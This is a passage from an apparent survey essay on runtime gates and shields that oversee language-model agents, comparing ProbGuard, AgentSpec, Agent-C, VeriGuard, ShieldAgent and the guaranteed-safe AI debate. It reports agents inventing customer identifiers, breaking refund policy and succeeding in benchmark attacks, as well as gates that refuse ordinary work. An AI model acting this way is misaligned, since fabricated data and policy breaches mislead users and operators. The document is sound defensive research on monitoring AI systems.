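A backup that only stops the agent can also prevent it from getting anything done. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested simulated robots among moving obstacles. Standard model predictive shielding intervened 124.1 times per run on average. In one of the hardest tests, two rotating walls with small openings surrounded the goal, and most of the trained robots never got past the first wall because the backup kept pushing them back. The paper's version searches five steps ahead for an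 action that makes progress and still leaves the backup available. It intervened only 24.7 times per run, but it needs a perfect model of an environment without randomness.

### Where a general agent can stop

For an agent that works with software, the obvious backup is to do nothing. This is usually fine for an email, because an unsent email changes nothing. But many tasks have no safe stopping point partway through, which is one reason it is hard to adapt ideas such as Simplex to language-model agents. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes how to do so as an open question.

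Suppose an agent is moving customers' addresses to a new part of a company's database. It creates a new table, copies the addresses, deletes the old column and then switches the company's website to the new table. If the gate permits the deletion but refuses the switch, the website can no longer find any addresses. The database may also be unable to restore the column. MySQL generally cannot roll back statements that create, delete or alter tables, according to its manual page *Statements That Cannot Be Rolled Back*.

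A refusal can be worse when the agent is changing a medical order. Suppose a hospital agent switches a patient from one blood thinner to another by canceling the old order and then placing a new one. If the gate refuses the new order, the patient gets neither drug. If the agent places the new order first and the gate refuses the cancellation, the patient may get both.

In both cases, the gate should have applied the test for recoverable states before the first risky step. It could permit the deletion only if it would also permit the switch, or if the agent has already saved a copy of the column and is allowed to restore it. This test takes one formula for the car, but for an office agent the gate needs a list of the remaining steps and what each one does, and many agents choose their next step only after seeing the result of the last one.

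### Undoing, delaying and handing over

A transaction groups several steps so that either all of them take effect or none do. If canceling one drug and ordering the other form a single transaction, a refusal leaves the patient on the old drug. This works within one system that supports transactions, but not across the hospital's records and an outside pharmacy's ordering system if the two cannot commit a change together.

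Staged execution extends the idea to a whole task by delaying its effects. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong et al., 2026) describes a system that applies an agent's file changes to a separate copy, holds its outgoing messages in an outbox, and records which results each change or message depends on. Once the task is ready, the system checks the changes and messages together, then releases or discards them all. This can reveal problems that no single step shows. For example, an agent might read a log that contains a password, summarize the log and prepare a chat message from the summary. Each step is routine, but together they could leak the password.

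Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows. It caught all 45 violations before they took effect, while rules modeled on existing defenses caught 14. But Cordon's own rules also defined what counted as a violation, so we can infer little from the result about harms those rules omit.

Staging fails when the agent needs a real response to continue. An agent that negotiates a price cannot leave its first offer in the outbox until the deal is complete. Cordon also cannot take back a message after releasing it. If the system crashes partway through a command, it cannot determine how far the command got, so a person has to review the case.

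Rollback undoes an action by restoring an earlier state. It suits files and other data that the agent's own system controls. For effects outside that system, the closest substitute is compensation, a new action that makes up for the old one, such as a refund for a payment. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system called SagaLLM that prepares a compensating action for each step in advance and runs these actions in reverse order after a failure. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that SagaLLM relies on a language model to find the compensating actions, and that the model may get them wrong.

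Some harms, such as emailing someone a secret, have no compensating action. Recovery can also cause new harm, for instance if an agent restarts after a crash and repeats a payment. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of 435 works on always-on agents included any way to roll back.

The remaining option is to hand the decision to a person. This requires enough people to answer and a state in which the system can wait safely. In December 2025, a power outage in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals across the city. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation first. Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but that the requests piled up and slow responses added to the congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk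 in emergencies* (2025) reports that many of the cars stopped at intersections, and warns that in an earthquake or fire, hundreds of stopped cars could block emergency responders.

The same could happen with office agents. Suppose 1,000 agents each ask one question a day, and each answer takes two minutes. If the questions arrive evenly, five people can answer them all in just under seven hours each. If a server failure makes all the agents ask at once, the last one waits almost seven hours. A strict gate like Ray's, which blocked 78% of tool calls, would make this worse because people would have to make most of the agent's decisions.

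### Recovering from an existing violation

All of these methods are designed to keep a safe system safe. Sometimes the system is already unsafe, because a power line has failed or the model was wrong, and the repair takes several actions. A gate that permits only actions that leave the system safe then blocks the repair, because the system is still unsafe after the first step.

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SiLR*, studied this problem with a language model that controls a simulated power grid. Some lines start out overloaded, and the agent has eight steps to fix them, with up to three proposals per step. SiLR tries each proposal on a copy of the simulator and permits it if it meets two conditions:

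- No line becomes overloaded that was not overloaded before.
- No overloaded line gets more than 5% worse, apart from a tiny allowance for rounding.

In three test scenarios, the agent fully repaired the grid in all 21 runs with SiLR. It never succeeded with a pass-or-fail gate, which required every overload to be gone after a single action, and it succeeded once without any gate.

A simpler alternative is to add up all the overloads and permit any action that does not raise the total by more than a small margin. The best gate of this kind succeeded in 9 of the 21 runs. A total can hide a serious change. If two lines are each overloaded by 10 units, an action that changes the overloads to 19 and 0.1 lowers the total from 20 to 19.1 but almost doubles the overload on one line. The gate also accepts the first proposal that improves the total, even if it leads to a state from which the agent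 makes no further progress. SiLR may refuse that proposal, and the agent then has to suggest another. The gap was smaller in a larger test with 24 scenarios, where SiLR succeeded in all 120 runs and the best total-based gate in 96.

Zhou and colleagues prove that under SiLR no additional line becomes overloaded, whatever the language model proposes. The proof assumes that the simulator predicts the grid's response exactly. It does not guarantee a full recovery, because the agent still has to propose useful actions. The 5% allowance can compound, so an overload could grow by almost half over eight steps. Zhou and colleagues chose the 24 scenarios because a conventional planning algorithm could repair them.

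This approach suits a power grid, where engineers can list the lines and measure each overload. A general agent would need a similar list of violations and a simulator for its actions. Some repairs also cause a temporary new violation. If a company has accidentally published customers' data, taking the page offline stops the leak but makes the service unavailable. If unavailability counts as a violation, a rule like SiLR's refuses the repair.

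### The verifier tax

Dantas and colleagues use the term "verifier tax" for a gap between blocking unsafe actions and completing tasks safely. Their evidence is the study in which a gate stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but agents safely completed fewer than 5% of tasks in most settings. They rate the certainty of this finding as "Very Low", partly because nobody has repeated the study.

The original study, *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), uses the term for the extra processing that checking requires. Agents with a gate processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text as agents without one. The gated agents also had a separate planning step, and the same model that proposed each action checked it against the company's rules. The study covered 2,970 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline and an online shop, using two fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, with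 20 and 9 billion parameters.

The 94% figure applies only to GPT-OSS-20B in the shop. The rate of safe completion was low even without a gate, so the gate was not the cause.

| Model and setting | Completed, no gate | Completed safely, no gate | Completed, with gate | Completed safely, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
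| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The study shows that this gate rarely turned an unsafe agent into a safe one, but the gate did not lower the rate of safe completion in any of the four settings. The results therefore do not support the claim Dantas and colleagues make when they grade the evidence, that enforcement reduces safe completion.

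Refusals did not make much difference to overall success either. In runs with a checking step, agents completed the task 21.3% of the time when there were no refusals or tool errors, and 18.7% of the time when there were refusals but no tool errors. Many of these successes broke a rule. After three refusals in a row, the gate let the last proposal through, but this happened in only 28 runs, so it explains few of the violations.

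Most violations in the shop involved made-up identifiers. In one conversation, a customer did not want to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the ZIP code 12345. The shop's software accepted these details, and the agent completed the task. Dantas and colleagues explain such behavior as the agent looking for another route after a refusal, but this agent had no gate. An audit found identifiers without a valid source in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's shop conversations, so the gate's 94% success rate probably leaves out many of the violations the audit counted.

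Sah and colleagues propose a stricter gate that rejects any identifier not returned by an earlier tool call. A program can check this exactly, without a judge, but they did not test the gate.

A gate can also help the agent find a permitted action. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, which applies its rules while the model is still writing a tool call, so that the model produces a compliant call instead of receiving a refusal. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and the score for useful task completion from 66.1% to 70.6%. But Agent-C replaces only one action at a time, and Dantas and colleagues found no system that plans a new sequence of permitted steps after a violation.

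## Shields already tried on language-model agents

Researchers have tested runtime gates on language-model agents that do simulated household chores, handle refunds and browse the web. Most of these gates check the agent's next action against a set of rules and a record of its earlier actions. ProbGuard also estimates what is likely to happen next, which makes it closer to a shield than the others are.

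### How ProbGuard predicts danger

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a household agent that may not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Experts choose the predicates relevant to this rule: whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. These three predicates sort every situation into at most eight abstract states. The experts also exclude impossible states and moves between states that cannot happen.

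Next, the software records runs of the agent and counts how often one state follows another. The counts give a Markov chain, which is like an MDP without a choice of actions. It describes what this agent usually does in this environment.

A move that never occurred in the recorded runs may still be possible, so the software adds one imaginary observation of every move the experts allow. For the fast cart that braked 100 times without skidding, this gives an estimated skid probability of 1/102, or about 1%. The model therefore keeps skidding as a possible outcome, but with a single estimated probability rather than an interval.

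A program called PRISM then calculates p(s), the probability that the agent never reaches an unsafe state if it starts from state s. This probability is 0 in an unsafe state and 1 once the task has ended safely. In any other state

p(s) = Σ P(s′|s) · p(s′)

where the sum runs over all next states s′. ProbGuard intervenes when p(s) falls below a threshold θ.

Suppose that at each step, an agent that is cooking has a 60% chance of turning the stove off and finishing, a 30% chance of continuing to cook, and a 10% chance of leaving the kitchen. After leaving, it is equally likely to return in time or to stay away too long. The equation gives a 92% chance of staying safe while the agent is in the kitchen and 46% after it leaves. With θ = 0.5, ProbGuard intervenes as soon as the agent leaves. With θ = 0.3, it intervenes only after the time limit has passed, and with θ = 0.95, it interrupts ordinary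 cooking.

The intervention can halt the agent or re-prompt it. Re-prompting adds a warning to the agent's instructions. The warning includes the rule, the current state and the predicted danger, but it is only advice because the agent still chooses its next action.

### The household and driving tests

In the household tests, GPT-4o-mini controlled a simulated robot on tasks from SafeAgentBench, a benchmark of safe and hazardous chores. The researchers learned each Markov chain from 30 runs.

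| Intervention | Threshold θ | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Re-prompt | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Without a monitor, the rates of unsafe outcomes and completed tasks add up to 100%, so every run apparently ended in one or the other. With the strictest halting rule, only 13% of runs did. Halting runs at random until 13% were left would have produced about 5% unsafe outcomes and 8% completed tasks. ProbGuard's predictions did better than random halting, but most of the reduction in unsafe outcomes came from halting so many runs.

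Re-prompting did better than random halting, which would have produced 25% unsafe outcomes and 37% completed tasks if it had let as many runs continue. It also beat halting at θ = 0.5 on both measures. But about one run in seven still ended unsafely with re-prompting, which is too many for a gate that has to prevent serious harm.

Wang, Wei and colleagues measured false alarms in separate tests with Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written code and contains no language model. They also measured how long before the violation the first warning came in seven scenarios that ended in a collision or a broken traffic law.

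| Threshold θ | False alarms on safe drives | Warning before a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 0.01 to 15.84 seconds |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.01 to 23.02 seconds |
| 0.7 | 100% | 0.77 to 38.66 seconds |

The longest warnings, at θ = 0.7, mean little because the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe drive. At θ = 0.3, it raised no false alarms, but three of its seven warnings came less than a second before the violation. The other four gave the car at least six seconds to react.

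### What would make the predictions reliable

Wang, Wei and colleagues also calculate how many runs are needed to certify a prediction to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. They get 185 to 1,016 runs for driving and 530 to 100,000 for the household tasks. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to a single proportion, also gives the lowest of these figures, 185. With the 30 runs they used, it gives a margin of 25 points, so if the predicted chance of staying safe is 90%, the true chance could be 65%.

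The driving figures also depend on leaving out the imaginary observations, which treats every unobserved move as impossible. Including those observations makes certification impractical. The simulated car stays in the same abstract state more than 99.9% of the time, so a tiny error in the probability of a rare move can greatly change the predicted risk.

Certification would not cover a badly chosen abstraction. The calculation assumes that the next state depends only on the current abstract state, so if no predicate records how much water is left in the pot, the model assigns the same risk to a full pot and a nearly empty one. Wang, Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds do not account for such mistakes.

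The chain describes the agent as well as the kitchen, so replacing GPT-4o-mini with another model would require new runs, even in the same kitchen. The researchers record the runs before deployment and do not update the chain afterwards. A warning is supposed to change what the agent does, so the old probabilities may no longer apply after one. Ray proved for gates in general that runs without interventions cannot show how an agent will respond to one.

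Speed is a smaller problem. Calculating the risk afresh takes about 430 milliseconds per decision. Calculating it in advance for every state and storing the results reduces this to 13 milliseconds with 8 states, 28 with 16, and less than 50 with 32. A language model usually needs much longer than that to choose an action. But 32 states correspond to only five predicates, far fewer than an office agent would need.

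### Checking rules one action at a time

Three of ProbGuard's four authors had earlier built a simpler system. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a language for writing rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. When an agent is about to transfer money, for example, one rule requires the user to confirm the transfer if the recipient is not a verified family member. Other responses stop the agent, carry out a predefined action or make the language model reconsider.

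AgentSpec makes no predictions and comes with no proof that its rules are sufficient. In household tests, also based on SafeAgentBench, it still reduced hazardous outcomes to zero in all ten categories, while completion of safe tasks fell only from 58.62% to 54.26%. In tests with risky programming requests, it stopped more than 90% of unsafe executions.

However, the researchers had written the rules from descriptions of the same hazards. One rule, which lets the agent pour liquids only onto listed objects, covered 96 of the 250 risky household scenarios. This shows that a well-chosen rule can do a lot about a known hazard, but it is little evidence of how well rules would work against hazards that nobody has described.

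OpenAI's o1 model wrote less reliable rules. Given a tenth of the risky cases as examples, it wrote rules that caught 87% of the risky code in the rest. Some of the missed cases involved sensitive files that the examples had not named. To prevent dangerous spills, the model banned all pouring, which would also stop the robot from watering plants. None of its rules stopped the robot from heating a kettle full of wine.

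### Agent-C and the next tool call

Agent-C, which applies its rules while the model is still writing a tool call, offers a stronger guarantee. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shop whose agent may open an order only after identifying the customer. The customer lookup must have succeeded, and the order must belong to that customer. The rule can therefore refer to the results of earlier calls and the shop's database, as well as the sequence of events.

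Before each call, an SMT solver combines the record of past calls, the proposed call and the rules into one formula. Agent-C permits the call if the formula has a solution, which means that

at least one continuation of the record satisfies every rule

A shield's test is stricter because the agent must be able to stay safe whatever the environment does. Suppose a rule requires the agent to order a replacement after canceling a patient's blood thinner. Agent-C would permit the cancellation because an order could still follow. If the pharmacy then rejected the order, Agent-C would still count the rule as satisfied, because its rules about later calls cannot refer to the results of those calls.

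Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C permits keeps the record compliant in this sense. The proof assumes that no other process changes the tools' data in the meantime. This may hold in a test, but in a real shop many customers and employees use the same database.

The Agent-C paper reports tests on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. It adds 17 retail and 17 airline cases in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. Agents with Agent-C followed the specified policies in every case, whichever model they used. This result follows from the theorem if the rules express the policies correctly, so a perfect score does not show that the policies cover every harm.

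With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C raised the share of retail tasks completed within the rules from 76.5% to 80.5%. On the airline tasks, the share rose only from 42.0% to 43.5%, so the agent still failed most of them. The gate in the "verifier tax" study rarely turned an unsafe run into a safe one, but Agent-C makes the model try again until it produces a permitted call or runs out of attempts.

Kamath and colleagues also translated the same policies into AgentSpec's language. Averaged over several open models and both sets of tasks, agents followed the policies 38% of the time without a gate and 82% of the time with AgentSpec. The researchers were testing a rival to their own system, Agent-C, but the gap between the two systems fits the difference in their designs. Agent-C can check that an order belongs to the customer who gave their identity, and it rejects any call that its solver cannot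 reconcile with the rules.

### When a language model writes the policy

Somebody has to translate a company's written policy into formal rules, and a language model given this job may get the meaning wrong. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 25% to 34% of language models' translations into a formal planning language were correct in meaning. In a single retail test, however, Agent-C got the same results with rules written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 as with rules written by people.

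*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) adds a proof to this step. A language model turns a request such as "the agent cannot email outsiders" into a short Python function that allows or denies an action. It also writes formal conditions that the function must meet. The system asks the user about ambiguities, runs automatic tests, and then uses a program called Nagini to prove that the function meets the conditions. If the proof fails, the language model revises its work.

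The proof covers the function but not its inputs. While the agent runs, another language model reads the agent's messages and fills in details such as the recipients' addresses. In an example from VeriGuard's instructions, the text mentions "alex@example.com" and a second person by name only, but the expected answer includes an email address for the second person. If the model guesses the wrong address, the verified function checks the wrong recipient.

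On ASB, the attack benchmark that Progent also used, VeriGuard reduced the rate of successful attacks to zero with all four models tested. Without a defense, the rate with Gemini 2.5 Flash was 51.9%. But a language model that judged whether each action followed the policy, without any proof, also reduced the rate to zero. When the researchers added VeriGuard's parts one at a time, the rate reached zero before they added the formal proof.

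VeriGuard's advantage over the language-model judge was that it interfered less with legitimate work. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, agents completed 63.3% of tasks with VeriGuard and 40.2% with the judge. Asking the agent to revise its plan was not a safe substitute for blocking the suspicious tool call, because 11.9% of attacks still succeeded. When VeriGuard did both, no attacks succeeded and task completion did not suffer.

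ShieldAgent starts from longer documents, such as regulations and company handbooks. Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *ShieldAgent*, use GPT-4o to extract rules, split vague ones into smaller parts and merge duplicates. Since some of the extracted rules may still be wrong, the system learns a weight for each one from examples labeled safe or unsafe. To judge an action, it determines which rules would hold if the agent took the action and which would hold if it did not. It permits the action if

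P(action) − P(no action) ≥ ε

where both probabilities come from the weighted rules and ε sets how strict the gate is. P(action) measures how well the action fits the rules, not how likely it is to cause harm later. An action can also break a rule and still pass if other rules outweigh it. This reduces false alarms, but it gives up the guarantee that the gate enforces every rule.

On recorded runs of web agents, ShieldAgent classified about 91% correctly and wrongly flagged 4.8% of the safe ones. Its results with a live agent were weaker. Chen, Kang and Li measured the share of successful runs that also complied with the policies. ShieldAgent raised this share from 22.8% to 50.7% on the software platform GitLab and from 67.9% to 80.5% on a maps site. With the best gate in the comparison, between a fifth and a half of successful runs on each of the six sites still broke a policy.

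The five systems differ as follows.

| System | Source of the rules | Future steps | Proof | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProbGuard | Experts define the unsafe states | Predicts the chance of staying safe | Possible with enough runs, but not for the tested models | Unsafe household outcomes fell from 40.63% to 2.60% with halting |
| AgentSpec | People or o1 | Not modeled | None | No household hazards under hand-written rules |
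| Agent-C | People or Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Requires at least one compliant continuation | Each permitted call keeps the record compliant | All policies followed on τ-bench |
| VeriGuard | A language model, with questions to the user | Not modeled | The policy code meets its formal conditions | No successful attacks on ASB |
| ShieldAgent | GPT-4o, from policy documents | Not modeled | None for the weighted decision | 51% to 81% compliance in successful live web runs |

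### Tests with newer models

The newest models in these safety tests, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, and GPT-4o-mini is older. More capable models may break fewer rules by accident. Without a gate, the small model Qwen3-8B followed the retail policies in 23% of ordinary τ-bench conversations, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed them in 93%. But when customers pursued forbidden goals, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell to 24%. In one case it tried to send a refund to the wrong payment account, which its instructions prohibited. It therefore still needed a gate, despite its better record in ordinary conversations.

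*SkillSentry* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a runtime monitor on somewhat newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The monitor supervises coding agents that follow "skills", documents with instructions for a type of task. A language model compares successful and failed runs to find actions associated with failure. When an agent skips a step or repeats such an action, the monitor prompts it to plan again. Success rates rose by 24.1% on average, and results varied less between repeated runs.

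These tests concern reliability. In one, an agent failed because it applied a setting for annual data to quarterly figures. The result suggests that recorded runs can still help newer models avoid mistakes, but it does not show how those models respond when a gate refuses something they are trying hard to do.

Other work extends rule checking to longer sequences of actions. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a monitor that uses a solver to check rules about a whole run and identify which action broke a rule. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) applies rules about order, timing and data to recorded attacks from two benchmarks. More detailed records allow more precise rules, but an attacker may be able to write part of the record. For example, if a rule depends on whether a document describes a payment as approved, an attacker who can edit the document can satisfy the rule.

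### How far these systems are from a shield

None of these systems synthesizes a shield from a learned model of its environment. AgentSpec, Agent-C, VeriGuard and VIGIL check rules, and ShieldAgent combines rules into a score. ProbGuard learns how one abstract state leads to another, but its model contains no separate actions, so the deletion loop has no actions to choose between. ProbGuard can calculate that leaving the kitchen has put the agent at risk, but it cannot compare returning to the stove with calling the user for help.

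Turning ProbGuard into a probabilistic shield would require separate counts for each action in each state. AgentSpec lists at least 17 household actions, such as "pick", "open" and "pour", so 32 abstract states would give at least 544 combinations. Thirty runs of ten steps each would provide only 300 observations, less than one per combination. Pouring water on a plant and pouring it on a laptop would also count as the same action unless the predicates recorded the difference.

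Researchers have built such shields for other kinds of agents. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that learns a range of possible transition probabilities from data and computes a shield that accounts for all of them. With high confidence, the shield keeps a reinforcement-learning agent safe in the real environment during and after training. It becomes less restrictive as the learned model improves. The method assumes that the environment behaves like an MDP, so using it on an office agent would still require a suitable set of states and actions.

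Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, doubt that this approach can work for language-model agents. Both absolute and probabilistic shields require knowledge of the dynamics that matter for safety, and Bensalem and colleagues argue that these agents' environments do not meet this requirement. They also object that Agent-C and VeriGuard cover only the user's intentions and policies, when much of the information needed to judge an action arrives later.

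In an example from Bensalem and colleagues, a care robot has to visit three rooms. A policy check can approve the plan before the robot sets out, but finding out that one room is closed for a clinical procedure requires current information about the building, and confirming that the robot is moving safely requires measurements during the journey. They therefore propose a separate check at each stage, with its own probability of success. If each check succeeds 99% of the time when the earlier ones have succeeded, all three succeed about 97% of the time.

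The argument about timing also applies to office software, where an agent may cancel an old prescription and only then learn that the pharmacy has rejected the new order. The claim about unknown dynamics is harder to assess from these experiments. ProbGuard's predictions were better than chance after only 30 runs, so a model of a few household tasks can be useful even when nobody knows the true probabilities. But the tasks were simulated, and experts had already chosen the few facts that mattered.

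## The dispute over modelling the open world

A gate for an agent that can act anywhere needs a model of people, markets and living things, with a known margin of error. Nobody has built such a model. Proponents and skeptics disagree about how much that matters, because until recently human experts had to do nearly all the modelling and proving.

### Why past costs may be a poor guide

The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro have proposed systems for which certain harms would be provably impossible. Tegmark summarized the argument in a talk, *Provably Safe AI*. Nora Ammann and Ben Goldhaber, two co-authors of the guaranteed-safe AI framework, made a related case in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI?*. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

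1. AI can write most of the world model, and experts can audit it.
2. AI can find the proofs.
3. Checking a proof is easy, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it.
4. Past costs are therefore a poor guide, because people did this work by hand.

Ammann considers current AI unreliable but very productive, which suits it to drafting models that people then correct.

Tegmark predicted that AI would revolutionize formal verification. He pointed out that a proof checker for Metamath takes only 350 lines of Python. He also described a small experiment in which a neural network learned to add binary numbers. Other software extracted the network's method as ordinary code, and a proof in the verification language Dafny showed that this code adds all numbers correctly, not just those in the training data.

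Ammann adds that a world model can be reused. Developers must repeat their safety tests for every new AI system, but a model of a power grid stays useful when the AI behind the gate changes. Goldhaber describes an "oil spot" strategy, which starts with infrastructure and software and spreads outward as modeling gets cheaper. They differ slightly on how far this can go. Ammann says the framework is not suited to making a chatbot verifiably safe, and Goldhaber says it is not suited to that yet.

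Ammann and Goldhaber also promise less than Tegmark, who wants harms to be impossible under the laws of physics. They want calibrated estimates based on assumptions that critics can inspect. One such estimate might be that an AI running power infrastructure has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding its limits.

Extending the model to more domains also means accounting for more interactions between them. Ammann acknowledges that a modeled domain interacts with others and that the model has to treat those interactions as uncertain. If every domain can affect every other, five domains have 10 pairwise connections and 50 have 1,225. Someone has to model each connection or assume that almost anything could happen there, and that assumption will make the gate refuse more actions.

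### Physics, biology and missing measurements

Skeptics point out that a proof applies to a formal description, which may not match the world. Carmakers, for example, would profit greatly from a proof that their self-driving cars never crash. They have spent heavily on safety, and engineers use formal methods on parts of the software, but no car comes with such a proof.

Biology is harder still to model. Proving that a new virus is harmless would require a model that predicts what the virus does over several years in a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. By comparison, researchers at the University of Illinois in 2022 simulated 20 minutes in the life of one bacterial cell with a deliberately minimal genome.

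Even a perfect model needs data about the starting conditions. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. A gate that predicts whether an email will mislead its reader presumably doesn't need a map of the reader's brain, but nobody knows which facts about the reader would be enough.

One reply from proponents is that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday matter, and that engineers have good models of fluids, materials and circuits. However, those models are approximations that people chose with the help of experiments, and each works only under certain conditions. Nobody could work out all the forms of ice from quantum theory without having seen water freeze. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists sound abstractions of physical laws as a research goal and says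 they "remain challenging to construct".

Another reply is to prove something narrower, such as that a DNA synthesizer rejects any sequence matching a list of known pathogens. This proof is useful and requires no model of the human body, but the machine would still produce a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

The most persuasive reply is that engineers can design systems to be verifiable. In Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, a person writes the specification, and the AI produces both a tool and a proof that the tool meets it. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that any fixed sound verifier fails to certify some compliant cases once they are complex enough, but engineers can avoid those cases by keeping their designs simple. Ammann thinks computer hardware is a promising place to derive a model from physics, which might make tamper-proof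 chips possible.

But engineers cannot redesign everything an agent will encounter. Suppose an agent sends a series of ordinary requests to another company's database, and they trigger an unknown bug that erases customer records. This could happen even if the agent's own software were flawless. To rule it out, the world model would have to include the other company's code, with its bugs. A gate for engineered systems can avoid this problem by limiting what the agent connects to, but an agent on the open internet constantly encounters other companies' systems.

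### Hatfield-Dodds's objections

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing tool that he estimates a million developers use. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he supports using formal verification alongside other methods but argues that many papers overstate what it can do.

He objects first that neural networks are far too large to verify. Even a small language model has billions of parameters, and a proof that treats them as exact real numbers can fail because computers round numbers. This is a serious problem for proofs about the network itself, including proofs about a neural world model, but it matters less for a gate that checks only the agent's actions.

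Hatfield-Dodds also argues that the guaranteed-safe framework moves the problem instead of solving it, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather people asked directly what could go wrong and why. Ammann answers that every approach relies on assumptions, and a written model at least lets critics find the bad ones. That is a good reason to write the model down, but critics may still miss errors that matter.

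His example is a proposal, which he attributes to Tegmark and Omohundro, to require DNA synthesizers to prove their products safe for humans. He says this would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since scientists do not know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. The number is rhetorical, and AI may speed up biology a lot. But some of the missing knowledge has to come from experiments, such as studies that must follow patients for ten years, and faster reasoning doesn't shorten those.

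Ammann would handle such gaps in knowledge by overestimating the risk. She notes that a very crude model of this kind would forbid all synthesis. Both sides therefore accept that a sound but useless gate is possible, and they disagree about how soon anyone could build a useful one.

The last objection is economic. Some people hope that verified tools could replace general-purpose AI, but Hatfield-Dodds doubts that hand-readable software can match machine learning at what machine learning does best. He also thinks a world with only tools would be unstable, because a user can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and having a robot carry it out.

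Events so far support him on this point, since companies now sell general-purpose agents widely, which was part of ARIA's reason for changing course. Tegmark proposes a legal ban on artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, much like bans on drugs whose makers cannot say how often the drugs cause side effects. Such a ban would remove the competition only where governments adopted and enforced it.

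### What AI-written proofs change

Tegmark's claim that AI can find the proofs looks much stronger in late 2026 than when he made it. On November 23, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s about the limits of computing with additions and multiplications. OpenAI released its own proof later that day (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) calls the result the most important in its field so far this year, and notes that the proof checker Lean verified Anthropic's version.

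A few days earlier, the mathematician Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis. The Lean version of the proof has 17.4 million lines, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). Reading it at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take a person about 600 days. Lean checks every step, so people only need to make sure that the statement and its definitions match what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis.

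These results support the claims about finding and checking proofs, but they are not evidence that AI can model the open world. In a gatekeeper, the world model is part of the statement that people have to check. If an AI wrote a world model of 17.4 million lines, Lean could confirm what follows from it but not whether it describes the world accurately. No small program exists that can check a world model the way one can check a certificate.

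Ammann and Goldhaber want models made of separate parts, so that each expert can audit the part they understand. This would help, but the podcast host worried that the model might share the agent's mistakes. Goldhaber expects some overlap, since AI systems learn from the same human knowledge, and he relies on audits to catch the shared errors.

The two tasks also give an AI very different feedback. Lean rejects a faulty proof, and the AI can easily try again thousands of times. An error in a world model shows up only when someone makes the right observation, and if the error concerns a rare disaster, that observation may come too late.

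Researchers who work on learned world models disagree about how close the field is to modelling the open world. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents could learn a predictive model together with an abstraction that software can verify. To support this claim, it cites methods that measure the abstraction's error. But the measured error can still be large, and the error bounds that Delgrange and colleagues certified were too loose for long runs even in simple control tasks.

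*Reduced-Order Models* (2026) requires a model used in a critical system to predict the result of each proposed action within a certified tolerance or flag when it cannot. It argues that learned world models have made the least progress on verifiability. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, warns that accurate predictions alone do not make a world model safe, because errors can also enter through observations, memory or planning.

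### What seL4 and HACMS verified

Proponents can point to HACMS, a program in which the US defense research agency DARPA tested formally verified software, including the seL4 kernel, on real vehicles such as a manned helicopter. The verified parts held up under sustained attack by hired experts. Ammann cites this success in the 2026 thesis for the program that Dalrymple founded, and adds that the effort of proving grew steeply with system size. AI has now greatly reduced that effort.

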